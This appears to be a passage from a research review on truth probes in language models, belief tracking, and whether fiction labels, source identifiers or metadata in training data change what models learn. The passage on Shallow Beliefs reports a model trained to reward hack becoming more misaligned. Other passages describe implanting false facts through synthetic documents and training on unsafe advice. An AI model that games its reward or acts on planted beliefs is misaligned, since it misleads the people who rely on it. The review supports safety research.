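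The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so the right-hand term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models, the probe trained without labels answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own answers scored 67.2 percent after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7 percent. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the unlabelled probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggested that the activations recorded the right answer independently of what the model was about to write.

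### A planted opinion

The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might record whether a woman named Alice would answer yes. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

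[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

A probe that tracks Alice's opinion therefore gets a perfect score, whether or not she is right. Consistency alone can't identify truth, because a person's opinions can be consistent too. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe or that the probe could be linear, so the researchers also ran experiments.

One experiment used film reviews that were either positive or negative. In one version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. When the prompt didn't mention Alice, probes trained without labels on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classified the reviews well. When it did, they predicted Alice's opinion accurately but classified the reviews poorly. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each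 prompt had a similar effect, because many of the probes learned to detect which word was there.

Within each of Alice's two opinions, the activations still formed smaller groups according to the review, so they still contained information about it. Farquhar and colleagues report that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. The methods trained without labels found the most prominent feature.

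It is less certain that this feature was Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end. Another experiment partly rules this out. In its prompt, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method still predicted the wrong answer she would have given. They might, though, have detected the answer that the prompt's pattern led the model to expect, which was the same one.

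### What happens when text calls a claim incorrect

A truth probe can also respond to the text that comes before a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a related hypothesis. The prompt called the premise "correct" or "incorrect", and a probe then estimated whether the hypothesis was true. Some pairs came from school science questions, about which the model might already have information. Others described a picture that the model was not given, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet".

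The table gives average estimates from the most accurate labelled probes on Llama 2 7B, which were trained without premises. "Supported" and "contradicted" describe how the premise, if true, bears on the hypothesis.

| What the prompt says | Science: supported | Science: contradicted | Picture: supported | Picture: contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise is correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
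| Premise is incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the science questions, a rejected premise had a smaller effect than an accepted one. This is reasonable because the premises were true, and a model with the right information could partly ignore the word "incorrect". The picture results are worse because the model had only the prompt to go on, yet "The children are wet" became at least as likely when the prompt rejected the description as when it accepted it. The probe seems to have responded to the mention of water and not to whether the prompt accepted or rejected the description. This resembles the moderation systems that flag counterspeech for repeating hateful words. However, the picture dataset has known flaws that let a classifier guess many answers from the hypothesis alone, and Schouten and colleagues think these affected the probe.

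The probes also reacted to irrelevant text. On the science questions, random characters in place of the premise moved this probe's estimate about as much as the real premise did. Probes trained on examples with premises were less sensitive to irrelevant text.

The researchers compared OLMo 7B before and after instruction training and found that the trained version's later layers depended more on whether the prompt accepted or rejected the premise. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent claims in its input as true, even when its own estimate differs. This would help a model follow a user's document, but it could also make the model accept claims too readily.

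Finally, they moved a premise's activations along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B. This changed the probe's estimate of the hypothesis as expected, by up to about ten percentage points, so the direction has some causal role in how the model draws conclusions from text.

### Decoding what a character believes

Apart from Alice's, the claims in these experiments had no speaker. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories in which a character's belief can differ from the facts. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers then added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained two kinds of probe on Mistral-7B, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether Noor would believe it.

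They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 percent accuracy. Some heads carried information about both the statement's truth and Noor's belief.

To see whether the model used this information, the researchers pushed the activations along several directions while it answered questions about characters' beliefs.

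| Direction of the push | Accuracy when the character is right | When the character is wrong | Both versions of a story correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

In the third row, a probe could predict the character's belief, but pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction had almost no effect on the answers. Successful decoding therefore does not show that a direction influences what the model says. Pushing along the direction that contrasted the belief with reality did have an effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent but lowered it on true ones from 73 to 63 percent. The share of stories for which the model got both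 versions right rose by only one percentage point. The push mostly made that model favour a different answer and did little to help it tell the two situations apart.

### Models trained to answer differently for Alice and Bob

A model might still represent the facts internally when it answers as someone who is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. For example, when asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the models learned to say yes if the city was in the Eastern hemisphere.

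The researchers trained probes only on prompts that named Alice, then applied them to prompts that named Bob. If the activations recorded only the answer the model was about to give, the probes should have followed Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers they mostly continued to give the right answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this as

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

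The method's score, the floor and the ceiling are all AUCs for identifying the right answer. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to prompts that named Alice. Overall, the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. On questions harder than any in its training set, it recovered about three quarters of the gap, scoring 0.79 with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

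This is good evidence that a model can represent the facts separately from the answer it gives a particular person. In later layers, though, the probes sometimes followed the model's output, so a monitor has to read the right layers. The methods that didn't use labels were also fragile. On Mistral 7B, they recovered almost nothing when the researchers varied the prompts' wording.

The set-up may have made the separation easier. The models had learned most of the facts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then added a simple rule for Bob, usually by training only a small set of extra weights. When the researchers changed all the weights, the probes recovered slightly less of the gap. A model that had learned a falsehood from thousands of documents might have no separate record of the truth.

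### Looking up who believes what

More recent work examines how a model produces an answer about someone's belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that Llama 3 70B works out what Carla believes is in the cup in several steps:

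1. It marks each character, object and drink with a tag for whether it came first or second in the story.
2. It stores the tags for the character and object alongside the drink, which links Carla, the cup and coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their tags to find the tag of the matching drink, "second".
4. It uses that tag to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

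The researchers tested this with another story, in which Carla came first and had tea. They copied activations from the end of that story's question into the original. Copying from layer 56 or later changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the wrong answer for both stories, because the copied activations held only the tag "first" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

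This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the proposed mechanism predicted a surprising mistake. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each test used 80 simple stories, selected because the model answered them correctly, so the mechanism may not explain what happens when a model confuses two people.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates a belief from the facts, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They identified two small parts of the activations in 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2. The "value slot" holds a colour. Changing it affected answers about reality roughly as much as answers about Anna's belief, so it does not record whether the colour is the real one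 or the one Anna believes. The "router" is active where the question is asked and selects between belief and reality. Copying it from another prompt could switch the answer from Anna's colour to the real one without carrying over that prompt's colour.

On this account, the model distinguishes the fact from Anna's mistake when it reads the question, so a probe that examined only the value slot might detect "blue" but not which of the two it was. The same may be true of reported claims, but the experiments used simple sentences about colours and materials. Steele and colleagues also note that an intervention can change an answer without reflecting how the model normally works, although they ran extra checks against this.

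### Role-play and fiction

Researchers have also tested whether truth directions stay the same when a model plays a part. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations that the model had not written, including one in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They measured

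margin = sum over questions of [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)].

For questions about chakras, the margin became negative, so the probe now rated the wrong answers as more factual. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the margin also became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", where the researchers counted "no" as correct. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth as the speakers alternated.

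Fiction had much less effect. When the model's earlier reply was an explicit science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's results for related questions barely changed. The researchers tested only two such stories, but the direction seems to depend partly on what the current speaker would assert, and less on what the model has said only as fiction. This is close to the difference between use and mention.

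These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose probe scored historical falsehoods about the same after a model learned to play people like Darwin. More thorough character training, which taught the model a character's worldview and had it describe itself in character, raised the scores by 0.12 instead of 0.05. It also made the model stand by the character's false claims 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent. The depth of the role therefore matters, but the two studies also used different models, probes and topics, and neither tested the other's set-up.

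A false claim in a prompt can also affect a truth probe without any role-play. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared false facts given in a prompt with false facts taught by fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, both made the probe favour the false answer. Telling the model that its training had included false facts, and instructing it to scrutinise its beliefs, weakened the effect of the prompted claims more than that of the trained ones. *Not One Belief* describes a similar effect in conversations between two models, where one model's assertion could shift the other's internal signal for whether a claim was true.

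Papers also differ on whether a probe should treat statements about fiction as true or false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about invented drugs and words from fictional languages as neither. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead treats fictional truth as one of five kinds, alongside definitional, empirical, logical and ethical truth. Both choices are defensible, because the claim that an invented drug cures a disease can be true within a story even though the drug doesn't exist.

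In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on one kind of truth often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. So models have some directions that cover many kinds of truth and others that are specific to one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested statements labelled true, false or neither, and concluded that common linear classifiers do not find reliable truth directions. A probe with only two categories has to label a statement true or false even if the model has no information about it.

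### Seen, inferred or heard

These experiments separate facts from a character's belief, a planted opinion and the answer a model gives while playing a role. None trained a probe to tell whether a speaker saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. Du and colleagues compared hearsay with appeals to authority and reports of belief, but measured only the models' answers.

Steele and colleagues came closest, comparing beliefs that the text states, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", with beliefs that the model has to infer from what Anna saw. Both kinds used largely the same value slot. In the untuned models, the part of the activations that controlled one kind had 74 to 97 percent of its usual effect on the other. But the two parts shared only about three of their eight dimensions, so the other dimensions might encode how the model arrived at the belief. Even if they do, that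 would only tell us how the model learned what Anna believes, not how Anna learned about the cup.

Researchers could also test a probe with the method suggested earlier for models' answers, changing only the speaker's source, as in "I saw that the bridge is closed" and "I heard that the bridge is closed". A probe could pass by detecting the word "heard", so it would also have to work on wordings it had not seen in training, and ideally on evidential suffixes in another language. Researchers would then need to replace the model's internal signal for "heard" with the one for "saw" and check whether the model became more confident that the bridge was closed.

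## Does labelling a document's source or status change what a model learns from it?

If a user pastes in a story headed "The following events are fictional" and asks a question about it, the model has both the heading and the story in its context and can use them to answer. Fine-tuning on a labelled document instead changes the model's weights. When someone later asks about the document's subject, neither the document nor its label is in the context, so the label affects the answer only if it changed what the model learned during training.

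*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* found that models sometimes misuse labels in context too. But models often keep track of where a claim in the context came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with one, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. Versions fine-tuned on documents that assumed the same facts usually stated them as their own knowledge.

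### Documents marked as fiction

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, measured how well models retain an explicit label after fine-tuning on labelled documents. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Two smaller tests covered 24 invented novelists and a mixed group of 50 invented entities. In one condition, text before and after each document stated that the document's contents were untrue.

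Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these documents and then asked it about the claims with no label in the prompt. The table shows how often the model treated the content as untrue, and includes two remedies explained below.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents marked as fiction | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
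| Unmarked, with Goggles ("fiction") | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Unmarked, with Goggles ("planted by Redwood") | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Unmarked, with in-context distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |

With the markings, the model identified the claims as fictional about 9 percent of the time on average, no better than without them.

*Believe It or Not* had reported something similar in 2025, using Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers began every training document with a disclaimer saying the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Neither version did much to stop the model from believing plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Yet models easily spotted the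 disclaimer when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

The Sheeran result doesn't quite fit this pattern. That claim should also be implausible to a model, but the markings made no difference. The two studies used different models and labels, so it is hard to say why.

### Editing the gradient

Penman's remedy, called Goggles, leaves the text unmarked and changes the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight to predict the text better. The experiments used a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which keeps a layer's original weights *W*₀ fixed and trains two small added matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes

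*W*₀*x* + *BAx*.

Fine-tuning through Goggles works like this:

1. The model reads an unmarked document, and the training procedure calculates the usual gradient *g* for *A* and *B*.
2. At each of these layers, a small extra network reads three things for every token: the layer's input, the gradient arriving at its output, and what *BA* currently contributes.
3. The network produces a correction for each token and averages these into one correction, *r*.
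4. The training procedure updates *A* and *B* using *g* + *r* instead of *g*.
5. Once fine-tuning ends, the extra networks come off, leaving an ordinary fine-tuned model.

The extra networks first have to learn which corrections to make. For this, Penman used a copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher saw a document along with a statement that it was fictional, and answered questions about it. A student copy learned from the unmarked document through Goggles and answered the same questions without seeing the document. Penman then adjusted the extra networks to reduce

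loss = D(student, teacher) on questions about the document + D(student, original model) on unrelated questions,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the earlier experiment on repeated claims. The right-hand term discourages changes to everything else the model knows. This stage used about 40,000 synthetic documents on 4,000 subjects, plus four larger collections, and took roughly 190 hours of GPU time. Penman then froze the networks and tested them on new documents.

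The share of answers that treated the claims as untrue rose to about 88 percent with the "fiction" version and to 95 percent with the other, which taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. Penman's headline figure of about 91 percent is close to the average of the two.

The model kept its other abilities. It scored 70 percent on TruthfulQA, the same as the original model. On a set of hard science questions, it scored 46 percent and the original scored 43 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The "fiction" version disturbed the model's knowledge of real facts related to the invented subjects about as little as ordinary fine-tuning did.

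The effect also lasted through 656 training steps on documents that kept asserting the claim, while models trained without Goggles increasingly treated it as true. But Goggles stayed on for those documents throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed it and the same claim then appeared in ordinary training.

The results also call for caution because they come from one author and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the effect disappears if fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate (smaller weight changes per step) than the one used to build Goggles. A more familiar method, in-context distillation, trains the model to match the teacher's answers while it learns the documents. It did about as well on the two sets where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject, whereas Goggles can be reused. I read this as evidence that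 a training signal rewarding the right answer about a document's status is essential, and that Goggles lets that signal carry over to new subjects.

The "Redwood" version comes closest to teaching a model where a claim came from. The model named Redwood in 79 percent of the answers that rejected the claim on the dentist questions, and in 10 percent on the more varied Sheeran questions. It never mentioned Redwood on neutral questions. But the attribution was invented. Goggles attaches the same status to every document it processes, so a developer still has to know which label each document should get, and each new label needs its own training run.

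### How deep does a learned belief go?

A model might call a claim fictional when asked and still rely on it elsewhere. The standard way to check is to use the three kinds of test in *Believe It or Not*, which measure what the paper calls belief depth. The examples below use the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

| Test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Generality: does the model use the claim in related tasks? | Write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget |
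| Robustness: does the claim survive a challenge? | Criticise a text that makes the claim, or defend it for four turns against another model |
| Internal representation: do its activations resemble those for known truths? | Apply a truth probe to statements of the claim |

Claims taught through 40,000 synthetic documents mostly passed all three tests, unless they were blatantly false. Claims in a prompt also affected related tasks but were less robust. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, and the probes caught all but the most plausible.

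Penman asked questions about the claims, including some that took them for granted, but set no tasks like the oven code. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that leaving out such tasks could matter. They trained eight models on false documents, and at one dose the models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8 percent of the time. The models' choices in a game that depended on the same facts shifted by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Later training on true documents corrected the answers but not the choices. So a model that has learned to say "that's fictional" could still act on the claim.

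A model that passes the behavioural tests may still not have fully absorbed a belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, indirect tasks and debates. The researchers then trained it to reward hack. If the model had come to see the practice as harmless, this training should not have made it misbehave elsewhere, but it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. The result may not apply to ordinary facts, because this belief was about conduct and the documents had to override an existing association.

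### When tags do change learning

In an earlier experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that a label can affect what a model learns if the model has had a chance to learn what the label means. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia in two stages.

The first stage trained the model on short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is a made-up alias for Cleopatra. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, while those with another never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which was reliable only from the data.

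In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 7B and T5-3B, and it grew with model size.

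The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked it who an alias referred to, it answered even more accurately if the definition had a tag it had never seen than if it had the reliable tag, a result they could not explain.

The source also seems to have affected how much the model learned, even though the model did not retain which source it was. With the words in the order above, a linear probe on the model's activations could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. The failed probe doesn't prove that this information was missing, but it suggests that a model could learn less from an unreliable source and still be unable to identify a claim's source.

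No other group seems to have directly replicated this experiment. The closest is a separate experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched one of the outlets. When that description matched TechNews for 75 percent of the 40, the model repeated TechNews's version for 92 percent of the other 20. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as models inferring how reliable a source is, but this is an interpretation, not a further test.

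### Why might a label get lost?

Penman suggests, as a conjecture, that the label is outweighed by the number of tokens in the document. For a document of *T* tokens, the training loss is

loss = −(1/*T*) × sum over tokens of log P(token, given the tokens before it).

If a 50-token label precedes a 450-token story, the label supplies a tenth of the terms in the training loss. After many documents with similar labels, the model can predict the label easily, so those terms change the model little. The other 450 terms still train it to predict the story, exactly as they would if the story were true.

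Nobody has directly tested whether a label works better when it makes up more of the document. In *Believe It or Not*, longer and more specific disclaimers worked no better on plausible claims than short ones, which is evidence against length alone making the difference. The tags in the Pythia experiment worked, but they made up a large part of each short definition, so that result doesn't settle the question.

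A better-supported explanation is that fine-tuning on labelled documents usually doesn't reward the model for using the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this for their tags by varying how often each tag predicted a correct definition. Tags that were right only half the time did not affect learning, and more reliable tags had a larger effect. In Penman's data, by contrast, nothing rewarded the model for connecting "this is untrue" with later answers. To test whether this explanation also covers ordinary language, researchers could train a model on labelled documents together with questions answered according to the labels, then give it new labelled documents without questions.

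Knowing what a word means may not be enough. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" instead of tags. The model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about details such as the person's country.

One kind of framing did prevent a model from learning false facts. *Believe It or Not* fine-tuned a model on chats in which the prompt gave the facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model didn't believe them. Disclaimers in chats, with no instruction to pretend, reduced belief only in the blatantly false claims. The paper suggests that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers alone, but it didn't test this. Alternatively, the prompt may have already made the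 replies easy to predict, leaving little to learn. *Inoculation Prompting (2025)* similarly proposes that the more strongly an instruction brings out an unwanted behaviour during training, the less the model learns to do it without the instruction.

### Would the results hold in pretraining?

Labels would help developers most in pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, but nearly all this evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models. No published study seems to have tested labels on false documents in full-scale pretraining.

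Some small experiments come closer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced their effect weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on a mix of useful and junk documents. Putting a special token in front of the useful documents made the models better at answering questions about them. But "useful" meant that the same subjects kept recurring in the documents, not that they were true.

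In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that a newly invented token marked a "quarantine" setting where unsafe behaviour was allowed. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, the model later gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had seen the same token in fine-tuning but had never learned its meaning. This supports the idea that a model needs to learn what a label means before it is trained on labelled data. However, the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts with similar wording could bring the bad behaviour back. The experiment also tested how the model behaved rather than what facts it learned.

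Labels could have a stronger or weaker effect in pretraining than in these experiments. Pretraining gives labels more chances to become informative, since other documents may confirm what a reliable source says and contradict what a satirical one says. Tags also had a stronger effect on larger models. But the effect weakened as Krasheninnikov and colleagues increased the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each weight update), and developers use very large batches in pretraining.

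Ordinary pretraining may not teach models to learn more from credible sources, even though respected institutions are presumably right more often in the training text than unknown individuals. *Believe It or Not* found that making the people and institutions behind a false claim more or less credible in fine-tuning documents had little effect on how well the model absorbed the claim. All the documents in that experiment agreed with each other, though, and the source may matter more when documents conflict.

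## How could training data record who said what?

Disclaimers in fine-tuning documents probably failed because nothing in the training rewarded models for using them. Developers who want a model to remember who made a claim have to decide what to label and how the label will affect learning. The four main designs differ mostly in how much text each label covers.

An invented news sentence makes the differences easier to see. On 3 March, the *Valley Herald* prints:

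> Mayor Ruiz said an engineer had told her, "The bridge is unsafe."

Suppose a newspaper reports that the mayor said an engineer called a bridge unsafe. Only the engineer asserts that the bridge is unsafe. The mayor asserts that the engineer said so, and the newspaper asserts that the mayor made that statement.

| Design | What carries the label | When the label is present | What the model can do afterwards |
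| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document identifier | A document, or each passage in it | During training; the model later writes it in answers | Name a training document that supports an answer |
| Metadata prefix | A document | For most of pretraining, and optionally in prompts | Learn from less data, and write like a given website |
| Rewritten claims | Each claim | Throughout training, and in the wording of questions | Estimate whether a claim is true, apart from who made it (planned, not yet shown) |
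| Source embeddings | Each token | Whenever the model reads text | Tell one speaker's words from another's in its context |

### Document identifiers

An identifier is a name or code for one document, which the model learns along with the document's contents. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four invented people. The identifiers joined the first three letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Training had two stages:

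1. In continued pretraining, the model read every document with its identifier inserted in the text.
2. In instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on questions and answers, the model learned to answer a question and then give the identifier of a document that supports the answer. These questions covered only half of the documents.

When the researchers then asked about the other half, the model cited poorly if the identifier had appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question concerns a single fact. Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better, though it increased the number of training tokens by about 80 percent. The researchers also got reasonable results with the identifier only at the end by training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing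 it, but this makes every answer longer.

The model named the right document for 47.3 percent of its correct answers when the identifier came after every sentence, and for 39.8 percent when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. The software allowed only existing identifiers, so the model could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

Training also required data augmentation, with each document repeated several times and its sentences in a different order each time. Copying a fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Perhaps a fixed order lets the model predict the identifier from the sequence of sentences without linking it to each fact.

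Every fact in this experiment appeared in exactly one document, in a standard wording. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some invented documents, and identified each document by its title. Their method, active indexing, adds two kinds of synthetic questions and answers to the training data. The first kind names a document and asks about its contents. The second draws on several documents, and the answer cites a title for each statement.

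The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's citations passed the test. For Wikipedia and web pages, the cited document had to support the claim. For the other two, it had to be the document the question came from.

| Documents | No labelled documents | Title after each passage | Title after each fact | Active indexing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 11.2% | 29.3% |
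| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% |

Repeating the label, which had worked on the synthetic biographies, barely helped here, because real questions often paraphrase or combine facts. Active indexing helped a lot, but about seven in ten citations still failed. The scores for Wikipedia start high partly because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Guessing titles can't explain all of the success, because in a separate test on the invented documents, about 40 percent of citations were right even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did.

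Simply repeating the labelled documents raised the model's accuracy at naming a document, given its full text, from 27.0 to 74.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. With active indexing, these accuracies were 95.2 and 54.2 percent. So a model can memorise which label goes with which text and still be unable to use the label when it answers a question.

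Both studies measure whether the model names the right document, but not whether it gives a claim less weight because of where the claim came from. If the bridge sentence carried an identifier, a model could add "*Valley Herald*, 3 March" to an answer, and a reader could find the article. But the identifier leaves out the mayor and the engineer, so the model could cite the newspaper as if its reporters had inspected the bridge.

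### Metadata prefixes

Developers usually know the web address of each page in their training data. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website before each document for the first 90 percent of pretraining. They calculated the loss only on the document's tokens, so the model was not trained to predict the name. The name still affects learning because it changes how the model predicts the tokens that follow. This weakens Penman's conjecture that labels get lost because the document's tokens outnumber them, although the benefits were general and did not include remembering the source.

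For the last 10 percent of pretraining, Gao and colleagues removed the names so that the model would work without them. With this step, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent after ordinary pretraining. An ordinary model needed 50 percent more text to match that score. Without the step, the average fell to 50.3 percent.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. This is weak evidence that the prefixes made the model more truthful. The researchers trained each model once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so the difference could be due to chance. The ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8 percent, which suggests that any gain came from better training in general.

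Replacing each website's name with a random string worked equally well. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, and did not depend on recognisable names such as Wikipedia. The random tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked similarly, except that they predicted which definitions were correct.

A prefix can also steer the trained model. The model answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly when the researchers put the address of a trivia site before them, and 53.6 percent when they used the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses also worked, including one that sounded like a quiz site. This is useful, but the model is adjusting to the kind of speaker the address suggests, and anyone who can edit the prompt can supply a false address.

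Later studies looked at which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made training text easier to predict. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, suggest that this happens partly because a full address often gives away the page's topic. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights and compared several labels:

- With full addresses or detailed quality scores before the text, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.
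- Quality scores with only three levels, placed before the text, did not help.
- Some labels also helped when they came after the text. In that version the model did have to predict the label, and the best ones let it match the ordinary model after 80 billion tokens.

The quality scores rated how educational a page was, not how accurate. None of the nine tests measured truthfulness.

Prefixes can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, with labels showing which rules had produced each string. The models then continued strings without seeing labels. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81 percent of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both did so about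 82 percent of the time. The model trained with labels seems to have relied on them instead of learning to recognise the rules from a few tokens.

If the same happens with ordinary language, a model trained on labelled sources might become worse at judging an unlabelled source from a short extract. Artificial grammars are very different from news articles, though, and the models had no final stage of training without labels.

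For the bridge sentence, the prefix would be the *Herald*'s address. It would help the model predict newspaper prose and perhaps learn how often the *Herald* is right. But it would apply equally to the reporter's words, the mayor's claim and the engineer's warning.

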